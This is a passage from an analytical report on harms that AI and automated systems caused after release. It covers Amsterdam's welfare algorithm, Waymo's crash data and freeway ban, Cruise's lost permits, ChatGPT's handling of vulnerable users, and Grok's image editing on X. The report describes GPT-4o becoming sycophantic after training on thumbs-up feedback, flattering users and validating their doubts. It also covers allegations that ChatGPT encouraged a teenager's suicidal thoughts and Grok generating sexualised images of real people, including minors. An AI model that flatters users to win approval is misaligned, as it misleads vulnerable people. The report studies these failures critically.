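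The city's auditor had found that the executive (the mayor and aldermen) left others to decide whether to use contested algorithms, although these were political choices. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), written the month before the cancellation, the executive promised that high-risk algorithms would need its approval. It also agreed to discuss with the city council how far bias can be ruled out. The Participation Council, which had earlier raised the problem of democratic control, ceased to exist in 2024.

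Some of the city's later plans share Smart Check's original aim but don't involve predicting anyone's behaviour. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to councillors from around mid-2024, describes lower fines and shorter repayment periods for people who ran up benefit debts by accident. It also announces a pilot in which investigators would check some cases at random, as well as those that look suspicious. Random checks would show how common errors are in each group, including among people whom caseworkers would never have flagged, which Smart Check's training data could not show. The city does not appear to have published any results. It also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

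## Waymo's driverless cars: permits by stage and crash records

Amsterdam's pilot covered too few applications to show whether its model was biased. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has far more data. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and Waymo estimates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The company expanded its service in stages, some of which California required, and in November 2026 the state reversed one of those stages.

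### California's permits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three kinds of permit for self-driving cars. The first lets a company test its cars on public roads with a safety driver, who can take over. The second lets it test them without a safety driver, and the third, a deployment permit, lets it offer the cars to the public. By June 2026, 36 companies had the first permit and only six had ever received the second, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators.

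Before the California DMV rewrote its rules in April 2026, companies did not have to complete a set number of miles at each stage. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), for ordinary cars, companies must now complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. They must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

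Fifty thousand miles is too few to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. On Waymo's estimate, human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about one every 265,000 miles. By the rule of three, a car that finished 50,000 miles without an injury crash could still have 16 times the human crash rate. The mileage requirement can rule out only very dangerous cars, so most of the assurance has to come from the safety case.

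To charge passengers, a company also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission. The commission leaves road safety to the DMV and examines the company's passenger safety plan, which covers, for example, how riders find the right car and reach a person if something goes wrong. When the DMV lets a company drive in new areas, the company must submit an updated plan.

This second check is narrow. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's arrival, arguing that stalled cars could block buses and trolleys, taxi drivers would lose business, and local governments had no say. Commission staff replied that they could consider only whether Waymo's plan met the existing rules. They approved the plan in August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV approved the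 larger area.

Before April 2026, companies testing autonomous cars in California had to send the DMV crash reports and annual counts of "disengagements", times when the software failed or a safety driver had to take over. Companies with a deployment permit had to send neither, although federal rules still required them to report crashes. The state therefore required less information at the stage when more people were exposed to the cars. The DMV now requires crash reports and total mileage at every stage, along with reports of system failures and of cars that get stuck in a traffic lane until a person moves them.

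### City by city, and freeways last

Waymo received California's first permit for driverless testing in October 2018. Hawkins (2018) reported that the company would limit the cars to Mountain View, where it is based, and four neighbouring towns. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. By November 2026 it operated in 15 cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

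Waymo goes through similar steps in each new place. Its cars first drive with a specialist behind the wheel, then carry employees without one, then take people from a waiting list, and finally take anyone with the app. The waiting-list stage in Houston and Dallas lasted from February to August 2026. Waymo carried more than 100,000 riders in Houston and nearly 150,000 in Dallas before opening to everyone. Age limits vary by location. Teenagers from 13 to 17 can ride alone in Phoenix and Nashville through a parent's account, but account holders in California must be adults.

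Freeways are the last stage of the rollout, with public rides starting around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025 and later in Miami and Austin. Police1 cites a 45-mile trip on US Route 101 from San Francisco's city hall to San José's airport. Human drivers have fewer junctions and pedestrians to deal with on a freeway, but any mistake happens at a much higher speed, and a car that can't handle a situation can't just stop.

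### How Waymo calculates the 82%

Waymo counts its crashes from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. It includes every crash in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault. The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways.

Waymo then raises the human crash rate to allow for unreported crashes, since NHTSA estimates that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense districts than in quiet suburbs.

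| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 1,023 injury crashes over these miles. Waymo's cars had about 182, which is 841 fewer.

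The result doesn't depend much on either adjustment. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction would be 74%. An inflated benchmark would matter most in San Francisco, which accounts for nearly 60% of the avoided crashes and 30% of the miles. Even halving that benchmark would lower the overall reduction only to 76%. Waymo also compares crashes in which an airbag went off, without correcting for unreported crashes, and the reduction is again 82%.

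Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions. Waymo's cars were in 88 of these, compared with an expected 169. They were in only 15 injury crashes with vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404.

### Independent checks and objections

Waymo did this analysis itself and has an obvious interest in the result. It has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation, though Waymo chose the benchmark.

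The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American motor insurers fund. The main problem, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), was that driverless car companies report scrapes that most people would never mention to the police. The researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes on public roads from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those, over about 50 million miles.

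Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers in the same areas and 81% fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The comparison somewhat understates Waymo's advantage because it counts all of Waymo's reportable crashes but only the crashes that human drivers actually reported, and people fail to report about half. Waymo's cars also rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

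The two analyses differ on San Francisco. Waymo found its largest reduction in injury crashes there, while IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, about half the reduction in Phoenix or Los Angeles. They measure different crashes over different years, and the extra weight Waymo gives to dense districts probably explains part of the gap. The overall benefit is well supported, but the figures for single cities are much less certain.

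Insurance claims do not depend on what people tell the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Property damage claims were 88% lower and bodily injury claims 92% lower. Because Waymo's cars are newer and better equipped than the average car, Swiss Re also compared them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and found that property damage claims were still 86% lower and bodily injury claims 90% lower.

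Some objections are harder to answer. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. None of Waymo's five cities gets much snow. The benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it can show whether Waymo makes the roads safer than they are now, but not whether its cars are better than a sober, attentive person. The human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for time of day.

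Counting crashes per mile also makes a taxi service look safer than it is for passengers, because taxis drive many miles empty. Between 2023 and September 2025, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California, 32.3 million of them with passengers. If that share holds elsewhere, its cars have about 1.28 injury crashes per million miles driven with passengers, which is about 66% lower than the rate for people driving themselves. Human taxi drivers also cover empty miles, so a fair estimate of the reduction for a passenger choosing between Waymo and a human-driven taxi is somewhere between 66% and 82%.

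Crash rates also leave out cases where cars block the road. When San Francisco lost power on 20 December 2025, traffic lights went dark and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to the California State Assembly. Someone could die because a stopped car blocked an ambulance, and Waymo would have no crash to report. California now requires companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

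### Why deaths are hard to count

About 1.26 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, human drivers would have caused about 3.4 deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have no deaths over that distance about 3% of the time, and two or fewer about a third of the time.

Federal records list two deaths from 2021 to mid-2026 in crashes involving any company's automated vehicles. If both involved Waymo's driverless cars, Waymo's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 2.7 deaths per 100 million miles, a range that includes the human rate. The national rate is also a rough benchmark, because it covers rural highways as well as city streets. Waymo does not publish a comparison for deaths alone and says it has not driven far enough to make one.

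With a larger fleet, Waymo will be able to show fairly soon whether its cars reduce deaths, if the reduction is large. If the cars reduced deaths by 80%, Waymo would need about 570 million miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. It drove roughly 50 million miles in the spring of 2026, and at that pace it would reach the total by the end of 2027. Showing a 50% reduction would take about 2 billion miles.

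In the meantime, the best substitute is crashes that caused a serious injury or death. Waymo had about three, compared with an expected 58. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but the exact percentage could easily change because there are so few cases. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time, so two or three missing reports could double the count.

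### RAND and the cost of waiting

About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, bases an argument on this toll. RAND modelled releasing driverless cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers, and waiting years for much safer ones. According to Waymo's summary, earlier release prevented more harm in the model.

An invented example shows why. Suppose driverless cars would take over 10% of all driving, and that share now involves 4,000 deaths a year. Cars that are 10% safer would save 400 lives a year. If cars that are 90% safer will arrive in ten years whether or not the earlier cars are used, waiting for them would mean 4,000 more deaths over the decade with no benefit.

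The example assumes that early crashes don't delay the better cars. The better cars would save 3,600 lives a year, so a public backlash that delayed them by little more than a year would cancel the whole gain from releasing early. Such a backlash is plausible. In a 2026 poll for a road safety campaign group, 81% of Americans said they were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars. But the model underestimates the gain from releasing early if cars improve faster once they are in wide use.

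The argument also assumes that someone knows the early cars are safer. To have an 80% chance of confirming a 10% reduction in deaths, a company would need to drive about 60 billion miles, more than 200 times Waymo's total. A regulator who followed RAND's advice literally would have to rely on simulations and data on minor crashes, and might release cars that were slightly less safe than human drivers. This is much less of a problem for Waymo, because its injury-crash rate is too far below that of human drivers to be explained by measurement error. RAND's case against further delay is strong for cars with a record like that, on the roads where they achieved it.

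### Cruise loses its permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed it to run a paid service at all hours. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews, stalled at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal power at the time was to suspend or revoke a permit. It didn't want to do either, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

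On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car stopped, then moved off and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise lost its permits for deployment and driverless testing that month, after claims that it had misled officials by pausing a video of the crash before the dragging began. It never regained permission to operate without a human driver. General Motors stopped funding the service in late 2024.

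One crash is almost no evidence of a crash rate, and nobody outside Cruise could calculate Cruise's rate because the company, unlike Waymo, did not publish its driverless mileage. But the video showed a fault that could recur whenever a person was trapped under a car. The alleged concealment mattered even more, because a regulator that relies on a company's reports to supervise thousands of cars can't let the company keep operating if it hides the worst part of a crash.

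### The freeway ban

Waymo paused freeway rides after its cars drove into closed construction zones in May 2026, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. In a recall of this kind, the company usually changes the software and reports to NHTSA while the cars stay in service. The June filing described more than a dozen entries into closed construction zones, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Freeway rides began to return in late July.

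On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California on 11 November and announced the ban on 17 November. The agency called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering areas where people were working, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

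Waymo answered that nobody had been hurt and no car had hit anything. That is only slightly reassuring. In *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, Hale (2026) counts 11 entries into closed lanes in the company's latest filing. Eleven harmless entries are consistent with a chance of up to 24% that the next one injures somebody. The 82% figure doesn't help Waymo here either, because its analysis leaves out freeways, where the company has driven too few miles for a comparison. The DMV also had evidence that the first repair had failed.

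The DMV could limit the ban to freeways only because the April 2026 rules let it restrict a company by road type, area, fleet size, hours or weather. Waymo could therefore keep driving on city streets, where its record is good. CBS News reported that in late 2025 the company was already giving more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles. By Waymo's figures, stopping all its driverless cars in California would lead to roughly 15 to 40 more injury crashes a month, depending on how many empty miles their human replacements would drive. With only its 2023 powers, the DMV would have had to suspend all the cars and accept those extra crashes, negotiate with the company, or leave the cars on the freeway.

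Waymo then also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets, where California has no authority. On 19 November it filed two more recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. One was for driving in closed freeway lanes, and the other was for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had already sent out an update for the second problem, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. It was still working on a remedy for the first.

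At the end of November 2026, Waymo was testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, as it does at the start of a rollout. The DMV will lift the ban when the company shows that it has corrected the faults, and has given no date. The DMV can't judge this from the number of entries alone, because 11 could mean that the cars failed at one closure in ten or one in ten thousand. A more useful test would count the closures that the cars handled correctly with a specialist ready to intervene. If they handled 300 varied closures without a mistake, the DMV could be fairly confident that they fail at fewer than 1% of similar ones, though with thousands of cars on the road it may reasonably require a much lower failure rate.

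## ChatGPT and vulnerable users: harms found after release

Waymo has to report its crashes to a federal regulator, so outsiders can count them. When a conversation with a chatbot leaves someone more deluded or isolated, there is usually no distinct event to count, and often only the user has seen the conversation. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of its GPT-4o model to all ChatGPT users, and discovered only afterwards that it tended to flatter them.

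The technical term is sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts, acknowledges that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### How approval became a training signal

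OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

An invented example shows why the weights matter. Suppose someone shows ChatGPT a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the clicks signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If clicks count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, with 0.72 against 0.58. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, with 0.70 against 0.60, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

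OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer Willison (2025) called the account relatively thin. The second account, published a few days later, added that several changes each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse in some cases. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish the weights.

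### Why the tests looked good

Before a launch, OpenAI runs a model on prepared questions about maths, coding, personality and other areas. The April update did well on these questions, but none of the tests that decided launches measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide.

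The company then gave the update to a small number of users and compared their clicks, preferences and usage patterns with those for the old version. Such a comparison, called an A/B test, can be as rigorous as a randomised trial, but OpenAI's measure of success was essentially whether people liked the answers. Training had just made the model better at earning thumbs-ups, so the test partly relied on the same signal that had gone wrong. A bigger test would not have helped, because the flattery was not a rare harm that a small pilot would miss. It was common enough for users to notice within days.

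Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried mostly about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the model's good metrics despite the testers' unease.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could reverse the release this quickly only because the model ran on its own servers.

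OpenAI then changed its release rules. Problems with personality, reliability or deception can now block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test results are good. The company also added tests for sycophancy, promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations, and planned an extra trial stage for volunteers before some launches. The blocking rule matters most because it settles in advance what to do when testers' impressions conflict with the metrics, though OpenAI both wrote the rule and applies it.

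### More than a million people a week

OpenAI said the episode had shown it how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In October 2025 it published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimated how often conversations showed signs of serious trouble. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), so even very small percentages represent many people.

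| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up. The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. If the share for psychosis and mania was the same in April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, about 350,000 people with possible signs of these conditions were using it around the week of the flattering update.

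OpenAI made these estimates by writing detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation and using automated systems to detect it. The company warns that detecting most of the real cases means accepting some false positives. Suppose that 0.10% of users were planning suicide, and that a detector caught 80% of them but also flagged 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 1.2 million people, or 0.15% of users, which is the published figure. Of those flagged, 560,000 would be false positives, and the detector would miss 160,000 people who were planning suicide. OpenAI did not publish its detectors' error rates with the estimates, so the true numbers could be considerably higher or lower.

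Even perfect counts could not show that ChatGPT caused any of this distress. In US government surveys, about 5% of adults report seriously considering suicide in a given year, so a product this popular would have many of them as users even if it had no effect on them. It may help some of these people and harm others.

OpenAI is unusually well placed to test whether its safeguards work. It could give a new safeguard, such as a reminder to take a break, to a randomly chosen group a few weeks before everyone else, and compare that group with users who don't have it yet. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.15% to 0.135% in the share of users with signs of suicidal planning, it would need about a million people in each group, or 0.25% of ChatGPT's weekly users across both. This measure would be imperfect, since people might simply stop confiding in ChatGPT, but it would be much better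 than a count with no comparison group.

### The trial by OpenAI and MIT

OpenAI had already taken part in one randomised study, with the MIT Media Lab. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. Participants typed, talked to a neutral voice or talked to a more expressive one, and they discussed either a subject of their choice, a daily personal prompt (such as what they were grateful for) or a daily impersonal one. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

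On average, participants felt slightly less lonely at the end of the month but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so these changes could have come from the holidays or the time of year.

The differences between groups were small. After adjusting for daily use, people who talked to ChatGPT ended up less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed, by about a tenth of a point or less on four- and five-point scales. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence. The adjustment weakens the comparison between voice and text, because voice also led people to chat for longer. Six minutes a day was heavy use in the text group but about average in the expressive-voice group, so the people who used each for that long may have differed from the start.

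The best-known finding is that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjustment for their initial scores. But participants weren't assigned to different amounts of use, so heavier use may not have caused these outcomes. For example, a breakup in the second week might have made a participant lonelier and also led them to use ChatGPT more.

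The study also included few people like those OpenAI worries about. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Based on OpenAI's estimated rate, fewer than one of the 981 participants would be expected to show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. In the other half of the project, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) looked for such people by running automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and surveying about 4,000 users. Most conversations were neutral or practical, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. An average over all users can therefore stay flat while these few get much better or much worse. A more useful trial would recruit people who already talk to a chatbot for hours and randomly offer some of them help to cut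 down.

### New answers, and how OpenAI graded them

For the October 2025 update, OpenAI retrained GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 clinicians. It trained the model to avoid endorsing delusions, notice indirect signs of suicide risk and encourage people to see their friends. OpenAI also added crisis hotlines and break reminders, and began moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

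OpenAI measured the results by estimating how often answers in real traffic fell short of its guidelines, running automated tests on conversations chosen to be difficult, and asking clinicians to rate answers from the new GPT-5 and from GPT-4o.

| Subject | Fewer poor answers in real traffic | Hard test, acceptable answers before and after | Clinicians: fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
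| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27%, then 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77%, then 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50%, then 97% | 42% |

The clinicians' column gives the most persuasive evidence, and it shows the smallest gains. OpenAI used the same guidelines to train the model and to grade it in the automated tests, so high scores on those tests partly reflect how well the model learned the guidelines. Clinicians could apply their own judgement, although any two of them agreed on only 71% to 77% of answers, and coin tosses would produce agreement about half the time.

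The traffic figures don't show how common poor answers were before the update. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning got one important answer a week, 42,000 of them would still get a poor one in the first case and 4,200 in the second. The reduction also measures the quality of answers rather than what happened to users, and nobody has shown that the update led to fewer suicides or hospital admissions.

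Independent tests have produced less favourable results, though none directly checks the October figures. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs to GPT-5 and GPT-4o. It judged 53% of GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 43% of GPT-4o's. OpenAI objected that the group had used the interface for software developers, which lacks some of ChatGPT's protections. The test also came before the update. In early 2026, Mount Sinai researchers tested ChatGPT Health, a separate product, and found faults in its suicide-crisis alerts.

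### Teenagers, and adults mistaken for them

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and turn off features such as voice and memory. If the system detects signs that the teenager may be in acute distress, trained staff review the case and may alert the parent. These controls work only if the teenager agrees to link the accounts and doesn't open a second one.

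In January 2026, OpenAI began widely rolling out age prediction, which doesn't require anyone's agreement. It estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as account age and the times of day the user is active. Users classified as minors get a version with tighter limits on sexual, violent and self-harm content. As a safety margin, OpenAI treats users as minors when the estimate is uncertain.

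That margin means restricting some adults by mistake. Suppose that 40 million of 800 million users are under 18, and that the system identifies 90% of them but also mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It would restrict 36 million teenagers and 38 million adults. An adult can lift the restrictions by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside verification company. Sam Altman has acknowledged that identity checks compromise adults' privacy but thinks the tradeoff is worthwhile. That depends on how much the restrictions protect teenagers, and OpenAI has not published a trial measuring this. A teenager who is afraid of their parents might also stop confiding in ChatGPT if it could lead to a phone call home.

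### The return of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Many users protested, and some described it as losing a friend. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

The GPT-4o that OpenAI brought back was the version from before the April update, but OpenAI's clinicians later rated it worse than GPT-5 in all three areas. Bringing it back therefore carried some risk, probably mostly for the people most attached to it. Removing it suddenly was also risky. In the survey by Phang and colleagues, the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode reported slightly more distress than others when the model's voice or personality changed. OpenAI compromised by keeping GPT-4o available but moving sensitive conversations to a safer model, which annoyed adults who had paid to choose for themselves.

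OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but given how many people use ChatGPT, that could be several hundred thousand people. OpenAI could have learned a good deal by following some of them, with their consent, for months before and after the retirement, but it does not appear to have published such a study.

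### The Raine case and the lawsuits that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents. They also allege that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. On the day the parents sued, the company published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, and it announced parental controls soon afterwards. The timing suggests that the lawsuit sped up these changes, though OpenAI had been working on some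 of the problems since the spring.

The case has moved slowly. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 12 similar suits (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026), including Raine (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). The plaintiffs argue that GPT-4o was a defective product, according to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, which represents some of them. By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026), so a verdict is probably a long way off.

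Causation is the hardest question for the families. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written for the companies' side, noted in early 2026 that the court had not yet decided whether OpenAI owed Adam Raine a duty of care, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused his death. A single case can depend on detailed evidence, such as chat logs, that no statistical study would capture. But because people don't sue over conversations that helped them, lawsuits can't show how common such harm is.

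Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the eight states mainly accuse the company of assuring the public, particularly parents, that its products were safe without good grounds for saying so. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. These claims may be easier to prove, since they depend more on what OpenAI knew and told the public than on what caused a particular death.

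### California's companion chatbot law

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. They must remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to an AI, and must take steps to prevent sexually explicit content for these users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A narrower New York law took effect two months earlier.

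OpenAI had mostly met SB 243's minimum requirements by then, so the law probably matters more for smaller companies. A reminder every three hours would not have reached anyone in the OpenAI and MIT study, whose heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users were in distress or if the operator got better at noticing them.

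### Character.AI closes its chats to minors

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented or famous characters, went much further. In autumn 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18. It called this step more conservative than what many of its peers were doing (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). A Florida mother had sued the company in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with one of its characters. A judge let her main claims proceed in May 2025, and the parties later settled.

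If the company can tell who is under 18, a ban removes the risk of a harmful conversation on that service, along with whatever comfort or entertainment teenagers got from it. But the ban can't stop them from going elsewhere, perhaps to an app with fewer safeguards. The company has not published evidence on where its young users went or how they fared.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Lawsuits, competition and the loss of its youngest users may all have contributed, so the failure does not show how much the ban hurt the company. The bankruptcy exposed a risk that no guardrail on the model's answers could address, because the company planned to auction its users' conversations, including those from 2.1 million minors' accounts. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that the opening $10 million deal, with a company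 formed a day before the bid, put no privacy limits on the buyer. Giella reports that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the bankruptcy court to protect users' private data, and Maryland's attorney general urged it to change the terms of the auction.

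## Grok's image editing on X: launch first, limits later

In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI let users of the social network X edit photographs by asking its chatbot, Grok. Within weeks they had used it to make millions of sexualised images, many of real people who had not consented and some of children. Grok posts many of its answers publicly on X, so researchers could count the images almost as they appeared, whereas outsiders can rarely see what ChatGPT tells a vulnerable user. X added most of its limits after the counts and complaints had begun.

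### What Grok allowed at launch

xAI did have a written rule. Its acceptable use policy prohibited sexualising children, but Grok published images of minors in minimal clothing anyway, according to Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). Users did not need a jailbreak. Plain requests worked, as AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit, points out. Nothing in the process checked whether the person in the photograph had consented.

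X also compared images with digital fingerprints of known child abuse material and of intimate pictures that victims had reported. This can catch copies of known images, but a picture Grok has just made has no fingerprint on file.

Other companies' tools had stronger limits. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests when Reuters later tested them, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*. xAI could therefore have known that such limits were feasible.

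The feature's design made the missing limits matter more. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, describe how people who wanted to make and spread a fake intimate image previously had to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the image in private and then post it somewhere. On X, a user could reply to someone's photograph with a one-line request, and Grok would post the result in the same thread.

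Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than whoever wrote the original post. In some cases a teenager had asked Grok for a harmless picture of herself, and Grok then complied when other users asked it to sexualise her.

On 28 December, Grok's account posted an apology for sexualised images of two young girls, but the feature stayed on. Three days later, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and interest surged. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to the *New York Times* analysis *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

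### How many images there were

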